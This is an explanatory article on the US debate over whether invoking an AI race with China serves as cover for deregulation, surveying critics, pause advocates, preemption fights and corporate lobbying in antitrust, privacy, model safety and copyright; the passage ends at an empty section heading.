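# AI accountability critics and the claim that the China race is cover for deregulation

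## Who the critics are and what the China race argument says

The China race argument is that the United States should avoid or remove rules on artificial intelligence (AI) because they would let China take the lead. In March 2026, for example, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of new AI data centers, the power-hungry sites where companies train and run AI, until the country had safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium amounts to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed and said he would not help hand China the lead, as Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, called the idea idiocy and said it would mean that China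 moves quicker, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Neither senator's remark was about electricity prices, jobs or pollution, which were among the sponsors' reasons for the bill.

In its simplest form, the China race argument is that AI will decide a good part of a country's economic and military strength, and that China wants the lead and is close enough to take it. On this view, a domestic rule slows American companies but not Chinese ones, so it gives China some advantage, which can outweigh the good the rule does. Someone can make this argument without believing that AI is harmless, or even that the rule is bad on its own terms.

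Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged the risk of moving too slowly to be greater than the risk of AI whose aims imperfectly match human aims. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes both. Technology executives and investors have made the same case to Washington for years. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, recounts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named a Chinese victory as the greatest single risk of AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer made a more measured version of the argument, telling a House committee that a moratorium on state AI laws would give the market time to grow and let American firms invest and compete with China and other countries. As precedents, he cited Congress's earlier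 ban on state taxes that singled out internet commerce and its 2004 decision to keep regulators from hampering the new commercial human spaceflight industry.

Officials also bring up the race when discussing rules about discrimination. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law. The law put disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies whose algorithms help decide who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job. The department based its case on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, but in the announcement an assistant attorney general added, without naming China, that success in "the AI race" depends on removing barriers to innovation.

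The accountability critics are a loose group of researchers and advocacy organizations. They answer the China race argument with the cover claim, which is that the argument serves to shield companies from regulation, whatever its merits as security policy.

### The policies in dispute

Much of the American fight over AI rules is about preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has passed no general AI law, so states have written their own, and a company that dislikes them can fight in each state or ask the federal government to override them all at once. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that would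 override some state laws, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), signed by more than a hundred organizations and a few state legislators, urged Congress to reject the draft. The signatories asked for a strong federal floor and objected to what they read as a three-year freeze on the states' work.

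Export controls are US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, meant to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. They cost American chip companies sales but don't regulate how AI companies treat their workers or customers, so a person can support both tight export controls and strict domestic rules. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would itself ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to any country without safeguards for safety, workers and the environment, and its sponsors present the ban as a way to stop a global race, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

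Industrial policy is the government's use of money, land, purchasing and permits to build up a chosen industry. One example is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized chip factories in the United States. The term used to make American politicians uncomfortable because it suggested a centrally directed economy. Fear of falling behind China did much to change that in both parties, as the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, wrote in 2023. So the China race argument can support both fewer rules for the AI industry and more public help for it, and the critics object to that combination.

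How much a lead matters depends partly on what the companies are about to build. Several frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, say they are working toward artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though people disagree on the definition. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If either is close, and the first country to have it gains a lasting advantage, a delay of a few months could matter enormously. Otherwise, it would be more like a delay in any other important industry.

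### The accountability critics

The critics work mostly on harm AI does now: biased decisions, surveillance, worse jobs, cheated consumers and, more recently, the burden data centers put on the places around them. They also worry about the power of a few large companies. Many of them doubt that AGI is near.

The AI Now Institute has argued longest and in most detail that the China race is cover for deregulation. By its own account, it dates from 2017, became an independent organization in mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, invited its leaders to advise on AI in 2021. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West run it. Its recent research covers AGI and the industry's search for revenue, surveillance-based prices and wages, the weakening of nuclear regulation to power AI, and ways for states and towns to restrict data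 centers. A 2021 essay by Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak, an early statement of the institute's position on China, describes the "arms race" framing as a defense against regulation. The essay also insists that both Chinese and American actors should answer for the rights violations they commit.

Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on December 2, 2021, a year after she left Google, where she had helped lead the AI ethics team. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her over a paper warning that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are expensive, harm the environment, and tend to promote racism. Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. She wanted a place for research rooted in communities and free of large technology companies' influence, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research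 Institute* (2021). Unlike most of the policy groups, DAIR also builds technology. The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* describes DAIR's efforts to let small language groups take part in designing and governing AI systems for their own regions.

Data & Society is a nonprofit research organization that leans more toward fieldwork. In 2025 its researchers studied AI's effects on work, mental health and the environment in Atlanta, western Pennsylvania, Virginia and California. That year it also began a series of policy briefs on "myths of AI", according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). One brief disputes that AI makes government and business efficient, another opposes a ban on state AI laws, and a third disputes that data centers will bring prosperity. The organization regularly studies labor, and its report on Black workers in Atlanta,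 for instance, looked at how employers and institutions there are training people for AI (*Beyond the Hype*).

The civil rights and privacy groups worked on older issues before they turned to AI. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American civil rights organizations, opened a Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023. The center's essay collection, *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, covers hiring software, the siting of data centers near homes, immigration surveillance and the value of state law. Charlotte Burrows, who used to chair the federal agency against job discrimination, explains that automated hiring tools base their predictions on past decisions, so they can repeat employers' past discrimination on a larger scale. She complains that talk about AI is almost entirely about profits and the race for global dominance,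 and leaves workers out. The center's vice president, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, objected that the June 2026 draft bill left civil rights behind, as Route Fifty reported in *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) writes model bills on chatbots and testifies in state legislatures. When the White House asked the public to list federal rules that needlessly hinder AI, EPIC rejected the premise in *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, arguing that the rules protect the people AI affects. Its director, Alan Butler, called an earlier plan for a ten-year ban on state AI laws "a gift to Big Tech", the group reported. The consumer group Public Citizen goes further, describing a "manufactured" arms race that lets politicians trade away civil rights.

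Environmental groups joined the critics over data centers. According to Daly, a typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office counted more than 100 local communities that had put moratoriums on data centers by March 2026. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns on energy and water, supports the federal moratorium bill. In *The Real "AI Race" Isn't With China* (2026), published in July, the group called the race a "convenient lie" that lets companies treat every environmental review or question about water use as help for China. The Center for Biological Diversity, Oil Change International and Stand.earth signed the June letter on preemption, along with AI Now, Data & Society and several large unions.

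These groups agree more about how companies invoke China than about AI itself. The signers of Demand Progress' letter say they are not against the technology, and Montoya-Boyer tells companies that civil rights are a catalyst for growth. Food & Water Watch, by contrast, expects both the American and the Chinese approach to leave most people poorer and with less power. The groups differ even more on AGI. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separates real safety problems from claims of human extinction that she considers unsubstantiated. Food & Water Watch describes AGI as computers that mimic human consciousness, though most definitions are based on what a system can do and leave consciousness out. AGI hardly matters to the complaints of EPIC and the Leadership Conference, which are about systems that already screen applicants or track people.

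The critics also warn about larger and less familiar harms. The June letter, which AI Now signed, lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and help with chemical and biological weapons, along with biased hiring and chatbots that have pushed minors toward suicide.

### Pause advocates

Pause advocates reject the race for a different reason. They want companies or governments to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI because they think it could escape human control. In their best-known text, a 2023 open letter, more than 1,000 signatories, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked AI labs to pause for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Accountability critics tend to think that the companies exaggerate what their systems will become, while pause advocates are more likely to take the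 forecasts seriously and find them frightening. Politicians can combine both arguments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders promoted the data center bill by citing utility prices and lost jobs as well as the danger of an AI "that destroys the planet". It also cited the 2023 letter and remarks by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that they would favor slowing down if others did the same. If a slowdown depends on others joining, what China would do matters to pause advocates too.

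### Chronology

- **July 2017.** China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.
- **March 2021.** The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report.
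- **October 2021.** The commission closed, and Schmidt set up the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with similar aims.
- **October 2022.** The US Commerce Department imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **November 2022.** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **March 2023.** The open letter for a six-month pause appeared.
- **January 2025.** Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.
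- **July 2025.** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that month the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.
- **December 2025.** Congress left preemption out of its annual defense bill, and Trump warned states not to regulate AI, as ABC News recalled in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).
- **March 2026.** The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill.
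- **May 2026.** Colorado repealed and replaced its AI act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Trump traveled to China for a summit, as Axios reported in *AI+ Government* (2026).
- **June 2026.** Obernolte and Trahan released their draft bill. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the moratorium, according to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).
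- **October 2026.** AI Now and the media organization More Perfect Union held a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani spoke.
- **November 2026.** The United States held midterm elections.

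## What it means to call the race a cover for deregulation

The AI Now Institute has made the cover claim since 2019, and its charge against the companies has grown over time. According to the institute's later summary, its 2019 report described how the idea of an AI "arms race" with China was catching on and looked at who was promoting it. The loudest voices came from the technology industry and the American defense establishment. The institute thought the idea was making both parties keener to support AI development, and that people were also using it to resist calls for slower development and stronger protections.

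Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, called the race "a really convenient narrative" in a press remark that the institute reproduces. She thought it drew on nationalism and on a fear of communism that had worked before, and that it made regulation, or a pause to think about ethics, look like an obstacle to winning. *China in Global Tech Discourse*, which she wrote with Ahmed and Kak, also disputes the narrative's accuracy. It criticizes the usual accounts for treating China as a monolith and reducing complicated questions to a choice between two sides.

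In April 2023 the AI Now Institute published a longer paper, which appeared in the documents of a House hearing in April 2025. It examined the race argument in three areas of policy, including antitrust and privacy. On antitrust, companies and their trade groups warned that breaking up American firms would strengthen Chinese ones. The institute called this argument "cynically promoted". It noted that President Biden's 2021 order on competition had rejected the same reasoning, and that Beijing was bringing antitrust cases against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. On privacy, companies argued that American consent rules are a handicap because Chinese firms can use people's data freely. The institute said this claim was loosely supported and cited China's growing body of data protection law, though it did not vouch for how well China enforces it.

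The third area was industrial policy. The congressional commission that Eric Schmidt chaired had warned that concentrating the industry in a few firms threatened American competitiveness. One response was a plan for a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The institute objected that the government would be renting the computing power from the same few firms. It also noted the awkwardness of praising free American enterprise over Chinese state direction and then recommending a good deal of state direction.

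In June 2025, the AI Now Institute extended this argument in *AI's False Gods*, the first chapter of the report *Artificial Power*, which described an "AI arms race 2.0". In the earlier version, from the mid-2010s on, industry had mostly used the race to fend off rules. The newer version added public investment, subsidies and export controls. The institute traced much of this to the Biden administration, which had attached some conditions to its support that President Trump then removed. It also admitted that the race had become a "double-edged sword" for the industry, because export controls closed a large market to firms such as Nvidia and Oracle.

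The same chapter describes how companies turned against regulation. In 2023 they said they wanted it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress it was essential. Fifteen months later, according to the institute, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute thinks good rules can help innovation, because they give new firms a stable market and a fair chance against the large ones.

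By 2025 the AI Now Institute was describing the race as an argument that companies use to block rules and win public money, and that costs some of them a great deal. Its scientist Heidy Khlaaf still uses the word "cover", but in the comment the institute quotes, she says companies are using that cover to concentrate "even more power and funding", which is a broader charge than escaping regulation.

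### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls the race a cover may be making any of four claims:

- Use: companies bring up China when they oppose a rule.
- Effect: the argument actually stops or weakens rules.
- Bad faith: the people who make the argument do not believe it.
- Unsoundness: the argument is wrong, whoever makes it.

People often make several of these claims at once. In June 2025 Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the idea that regulation would lose the race a "fraud" by companies that just want to make a profit, as Axios reported in *Murphy without AI regulation US loses* (2025). "Fraud" suggests that the idea is false and that the companies know it. Yet Murphy did not reject the race, and held that the United States needs regulation to beat China.

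The easiest claim to prove is that companies used the China race to argue against regulation, since lobbying leaves letters, testimony and advertisements behind. Most of the evidence AI Now collected is of this kind. It does not show that anyone was cynical, because a company that honestly feared China would also have said so when Congress was considering a bill to break it up. It would be stronger evidence of cynicism if a company warned about China only when a rule threatened it and otherwise showed no concern.

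To prove that the China argument had an effect, the critics would need to show that a rule had enough support to pass and that officials dropped it because of China. A bill's failure after a lobbyist mentions China isn't enough, because most bills in Congress fail anyway. Insiders do think the argument works. Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who start out in favor of regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done in Washington. Both accounts are impressions, and Andreessen is assessing his own influence.

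A better test came on May 21, 2026, when Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order was expected to set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see AI models before their release. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). But people who spoke to Nextgov were not sure why he had postponed the signing, and some said that several technology executives could not make the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). The order Trump signed in June encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order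 after postponement last month*, 2026).

If Trump meant what he told reporters, worry about China delayed a voluntary measure by a few weeks. It may also have helped to shorten the access period, though company lobbying or ordinary bargaining between agencies could also explain that. This is some evidence that invoking China affects policy, but it is weaker than the headlines in May suggested. Invoking China clearly failed in another case, when Thierer and others cited it in support of the moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate still struck the moratorium almost unanimously.

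Proving bad faith requires evidence of what people believe, such as private statements that contradict public ones. In the best-known example, Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials, starting in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up, according to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*. When they asked for his source, he said that he had "heard things". One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch. This is damaging, but it concerns one man who wanted money, and it is weak evidence of whether other executives mean what they say when they oppose a rule. Altman's later change of mind about regulation suggests that his support for it was shallow, but doesn't show what he thinks of China.

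Some evidence counts against the claim that the race is a cover. The NonZero Newsletter criticizes both companies for playing "the China card", but judges that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more sincere in his views on China than Altman. This is one writer's judgment, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) offers stronger evidence. It quotes Axios reporters on their background conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but they were unusually blunt in private that keeping ahead of China came first. They would have had less reason to stress the race in private if it had been a show for the public. Still, officials who sincerely believe in the race could have picked up the idea from executives who don't.

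Whether the race argument is sound doesn't depend on what anyone believes. To show that it is unsound, critics need facts about what China is trying to do, what a given rule would cost American developers, and how much a lead is worth. They don't have to deny that there is a rivalry. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) accepts that AI raises real national security problems and concludes that they call for stronger rules.

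Suppose an executive sincerely believes that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous for the United States. Her state proposes that companies audit their hiring software for bias. The audits would cost her firm money, and she testifies that they would help China. She is using the race to oppose regulation, which is self-serving but not bad faith. If the legislature passes the bill anyway, her argument has had no effect. Whether it is sound depends on whether auditing hiring software slows down the AI work that matters to the rivalry, not on her sincerity. Conversely, a lobbyist who cares nothing about China might correctly tell a legislature how some other rule would hold American developers back.

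The critics could drop the charge of bad faith without weakening their case much. They want legislators to stop treating China as a reason to reject rules, and for that they have to show that the argument is unsound. Evidence that the argument is being used, and that it is having an effect, makes the matter urgent. Bad faith is the hardest of the four claims to prove, and alleging it mostly makes the dispute angrier.

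### The motive objection

The main objection to the cover claim is that pointing out who gains from the China race argument does not refute it. A company that would save money if a bill failed may still be right that the bill is harmful. The company's profits don't affect whether China is close behind or whether the bill would slow American developers.

The objection gets stronger when readers apply the same standard to everyone. The Transformer article on how companies sold the race to Washington discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The same foundation funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that the article says influenced the Biden administration's thinking about China. That is no reason to dismiss the article, but a reader who dismisses Andreessen because of his investments would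 have to dismiss it too. The same reader would have to dismiss most other sources, since defense contractors, universities and advocacy groups all have something to gain from one answer or another.

The critics' best reply is that a company's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask it for proof. Much of the China race argument depends on facts that legislators can't easily check and often learn from the companies, such as how much a rule would cost or how far Chinese developers have got. If a company would say that a rule helps China whether or not it does, its saying so is hardly evidence. This reply works even if the executives are sincere, since people find it easy to believe what suits them.

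When intelligence officials heard about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" from a man who wanted money, they did roughly what the reply recommends. They asked for his source, and when he couldn't provide one, one of them looked into the claim. Figures should be checked the same way. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon and won a $249 million deal with it in 2022, according to Transformer. The figure may be right, but a legislator should want it from someone who doesn't profit from higher AI spending.

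Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill and later said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The AI Now Institute describes this as waffling. But the bill would have applied to Anthropic, so by the critics' own reasoning its lukewarm approval is better evidence than the alarm of the bill's opponents. This evidence is imperfect, since a large developer can sometimes comply with a rule more easily than its smaller rivals can.

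The reply gives readers reason to trust a company's word less, but it doesn't weaken an argument that relies on public facts. Anyone can read China's 2017 AI plan, and its meaning doesn't depend on who quotes it. The reply also applies to the critics. Food & Water Watch campaigns against data centers, so its claim that the United States doesn't need the largest ones to beat China needs checking as much as Wang's does. The group argues that the AI that dominates in China is embedded in machines and takes less computing power.

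### Deregulation or selective support

Some of the critics now doubt that "deregulation" is the right word. *The Big AI State* (2026), by Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, is the fullest statement of this view. "The problem is not that President Trump is deregulating the AI industry," Chen writes. He objects instead that the government is using great power to steer the industry toward goals that he expects to hurt workers, communities and the environment.

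Chen describes three kinds of help, one of which is for data centers. The administration has told agencies to let more projects skip environmental review, and the Energy Department has picked four federal sites for AI data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A July 2025 order promises loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements, though the details were still missing when he wrote. The largest sum he mentions is indirect help from a tariff exemption for computer equipment, which cost the Treasury an estimated $19 billion in 2025.

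Exports are the second kind. Under another July 2025 order, the Commerce Department chooses packages of American chips, models and software to promote abroad, and federal lenders can help finance them. A former official who helped write the administration's AI plan says the main purpose is to get AI data centers built in other countries. The program can also favor countries whose rules are "pro-innovation", so this state support can put pressure on foreign governments to regulate less.

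The third is ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to put $8.9 billion into the chipmaker Intel for 9.9 percent of the company. A month earlier the Pentagon had paid $400 million for 15 percent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. It also promised to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years at double the market rate. The government took no seats on Intel's board, which Chen sees as a wasted chance to ask for something in return, such as a voice for workers.

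He concedes that the sums are modest so far. Five large technology companies invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025, nearly forty times what the government put into Intel. He also concedes that the administration has removed real protections, including Biden-era guidance on algorithmic discrimination, and is trying to block state and local rules. Some of the support he describes is itself deregulation, such as letting data centers skip environmental review.

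Alondra Nelson, who for a time led the White House science office under Biden, reached a similar view in *Science* a few days before Chen's brief. In *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026), she wrote that one of the most interventionist technology policies in a generation has "cloaked itself in the language of deregulation". On a panel that Chen moderated, she called the policy a rearrangement. The administration has weakened agencies that were investigating AI fraud, monopoly and job discrimination, while steering the industry through stakes in companies, trade policy, visas and research funding. She said in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026) that these tools come without public notice, a comment period or judicial review. Critics therefore lose some of the channels they used to raise objections.

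Legal scholars Maroussia Lévesque and Sacha Alanoca argued in October 2025 that both Biden and Trump shaped AI heavily while professing faith in free markets, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't be fooled. The US is regulating AI* (2025). The Trump administration's proposals to Congress fit this pattern. Five of their seven parts call for new federal action, on issues such as child safety and fraud, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*. The NYU center finds the deregulation in a narrow but important area, the development of the most advanced models, which the administration wants to stop states from regulating. States would keep their powers over child protection, consumer fraud, zoning and their own use of AI. Bias in hiring, one of the accountability critics' main concerns, is not among the exceptions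 the center lists.

On the same Data & Society panel, the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. argued instead that the administration is using AI as cover for a last attempt to secure American primacy by making other countries depend on American chips and cloud services. If he is right, the contest with China is the administration's real aim. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the contest to protect themselves, although the administration and the companies could be using each other.

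"Selective state support" is the better name for the policy as a whole, because it covers the money and the diplomacy, and "selective" allows for the firms that lose, such as chipmakers shut out of China. But "deregulation" is still the right word for what is happening to the rules that most of the critics work on. If someone rejected by hiring software is worse off, for example, it is because an agency has stopped looking for discrimination or a federal law has overridden her state's law, not because the government has a stake in Intel.

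The choice of word also affects how convincing the cover claim is. When a company cites China to avoid having to test its software for bias, the requirement has little to do with the rivalry, and a legislator has good reason to be suspicious. But when the Pentagon bought its stake in MP Materials, it had a reason to worry about China that didn't come from lobbyists. The United States imports about 80 percent of the rare earths it uses, and China has restricted its exports of them, as Chen himself notes. The Pentagon may still have paid too much for the shares and asked for too little in return.

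## How companies have used China to argue against regulation

Technology companies were citing China against regulation years before ChatGPT. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified in the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had worked with the Trump campaign, harvested data from 87 million Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes, which included the answer "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator asked about splitting up Facebook, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). Since then companies and their allies have made the same argument about privacy law, safety testing and copyright.

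### Antitrust

The notes are good evidence that Facebook planned to use the argument, because Zuckerberg did not mean the public to see them. It is less clear whether he believed it. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* contrasts the notes with his earlier courtship of Beijing. He had lectured in Mandarin and gone jogging in the smog, and Facebook had reportedly been developing software to censor posts by region in the hope of expanding into China. His warnings about China look opportunistic because he started making them when Congress might break up his company. But China was blocking Facebook at the time, and a company can want to enter a market while fearing the firms already there.

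In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that Americans also worried about the power of Chinese technology companies, which nobody was going to break up. The AI Now Institute quotes this as her own warning. The Hill's *Sandberg says breaking up Facebook wouldn't fix its problems* quotes her more fully, and there she presents the worry as something she had heard from people in both parties in private meetings in Washington. Repeating the worry suited Facebook, and she may have prompted it in those meetings. But if her account is accurate, politicians already had this worry, and Facebook was partly repeating it back to them.

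In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six bipartisan antitrust bills, four of them aimed at Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Those four bills would have stopped the companies from favoring their own products, limited which firms they could buy, made them sell some lines of business, and required them to let outside services connect to theirs. That September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group to which all four companies belong, responded with *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills*, a paper by the law firm King & Spalding. The paper began with America's "innovation race with China" and asked Congress to get briefings from the intelligence agencies before going further.

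The lawyers argued that the duty to let outside services connect came without meaningful security requirements, so Chinese companies could use it to demand access to American platforms and data. They also said that the limits on acquisitions would bind only a handful of American buyers, which might let foreign ones buy promising firms cheaply. If the objection about access was right, Congress could have excluded companies under a hostile government's control and kept the rest of the bill. The lawyers' broader argument was that American platforms need their size to compete with China and to catch foreign propaganda. In support, they quoted Eric Schmidt's commission on how more users lead to better algorithms, although the commission had also warned about concentration in the industry. No amendment could meet this broader objection, because it would count against almost any attempt to break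 up a large technology company.

Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence who had joined King & Spalding, helped write the paper, according to Bloomberg News' *Antitrust Bills Risk National Security, Tech-Funded Study Says* (2021). Two days after that report, news emerged of a letter from Coats and eleven other former security officials, including the former defense secretary Leon Panetta, urging Congress to hold off on the bills. They argued that the United States could lose its technological edge if it broke up American companies while leaving Huawei and Tencent alone. Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) pointed out that they did not mention Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies. Axios also found that several signatories had joined the boards of organizations that take money from technology firms or work for them.

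The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) goes further, saying that a Politico investigation tied all twelve signatories to organizations linked to or funded by big technology companies. The footnote gives the title and date of a different Politico article, about a group backed by technology giants that claimed thousands of members. Its link leads to a September 2021 story about former security officials' ties to the industry, so the wrong title is probably a slip. Even so, Axios's count of "several" signatories and Coats's work on the trade group's paper are better established.

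The American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns against monopolies, answered in an October letter to House leaders that the former officials wanted the government to protect monopolists as state-supported national champions. The officials had criticized China for that same policy. Other former security officials supported the bills and thought the companies were using China as a bogeyman, according to the Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google*.

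In 2022 Robert O'Brien, President Trump's former national security adviser, and two other former officials made a similar appeal, telling congressional leaders that China would welcome any federal action that weakened the American technology industry. They did not disclose that the CCIA was paying O'Brien's consulting firm. *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* (Fang, 2024) reported that tax records show payments of at least $1,012,500. The CCIA meanwhile cited O'Brien's concerns about China as though he were a neutral expert.

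O'Brien may have believed everything in the letter. But it carried weight because its authors seemed to speak from experience rather than for a client, and members of Congress could not take into account a payment they did not know about. "Cover" is a fair word for this episode because the security argument concealed a commercial sponsor.

### Privacy

At the 2018 hearing, Zuckerberg also brought up China when answering Senator Orrin Hatch about privacy. He said companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate there or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute reports him as saying that consent requirements create this risk, which overstates his remark, since he accepted a consent requirement in the same sentence. He did not say which rules would keep American firms from innovating.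 Quartz attributed China's lead largely to its government, which backed face recognition companies and used their products for public surveillance. Looser consent rules in America would not have given American firms a comparable government customer.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, cited China in opposing the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022. Crenshaw (2022), an executive at the Chamber, warned that the bill could make companies carry out unnecessary impact assessments before they release AI, and so put the United States at a disadvantage in its race with China. An impact assessment is a study of the harm a system might do and to whom, and accountability critics often ask for one. Crenshaw spends only one paragraph of his article on China. He gives more space to the cost for small businesses, the discretion the bill would give the Federal Trade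 Commission, lawsuits by individuals, and the state laws the bill would leave in place. AI Now quotes the China paragraph, which on its own gives the wrong idea of what worried the Chamber most.

Two years later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had hardly changed its demands, but it now cited the race as a reason to pass a privacy law. It told a congressional committee that America was racing China to develop and deploy AI, and that this would require public trust. It wanted a national law that did not let individuals sue.

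Politicians also make the argument on their own. At a House hearing in June 2026 on a bill to replace 22 state privacy laws with a national standard, the Republican committee chairman, Brett Guthrie, said that the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate. He added that people's data needed protection. EPIC's deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, argued that the new standard would be weaker than the weakest state law, according to *US Privacy Bill Sparks Heated Debate Over AI and Data Rules* (2026).

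### Model safety and copyright

California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests for the most powerful AI models. While the state was considering the bill, Transformer reports, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians it would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged them to contact their legislators. Opponents also relied widely on ordinary economic arguments about innovation, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

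SB 1047 bore more directly on the rivalry with China than any privacy or antitrust bill, because it covered the models that a government would most want to have first. The claim that it would slow American developers therefore deserved a serious answer. But the bill's opponents needed to say how many weeks the tests would take or how much they would cost, and whether Chinese developers could catch up in that time, which a warning that China would "take the lead" does not do.

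Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta has spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The group later turned its attention to state AI laws.

OpenAI made the most thorough use of the argument in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It cited the need to beat China to justify faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright restrictions on material used to train models. Google's submission also described a global competition that policy decisions would settle, as Abiri notes. The administration had already said it wanted American dominance in AI, so companies had a strong reason to phrase their requests that way, whether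 or not they believed the argument.

Companies have also applied the China argument to copyright. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it under copyright. If American companies had to license all of it and Chinese companies could take it for free, the Americans would pay more and perhaps have less to train on. This is a better argument than the one against impact assessments, because copyright rules affect training data, which every large model needs. But it leaves out that licensing might cost a rich company very little compared with its spending on chips, and that the money would go largely to American writers, publishers and artists. OpenAI was also defending itself against copyright lawsuits at the time, so it had a great deal to gain from the change whether or not China was catching up.

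### Two studies of the race argument

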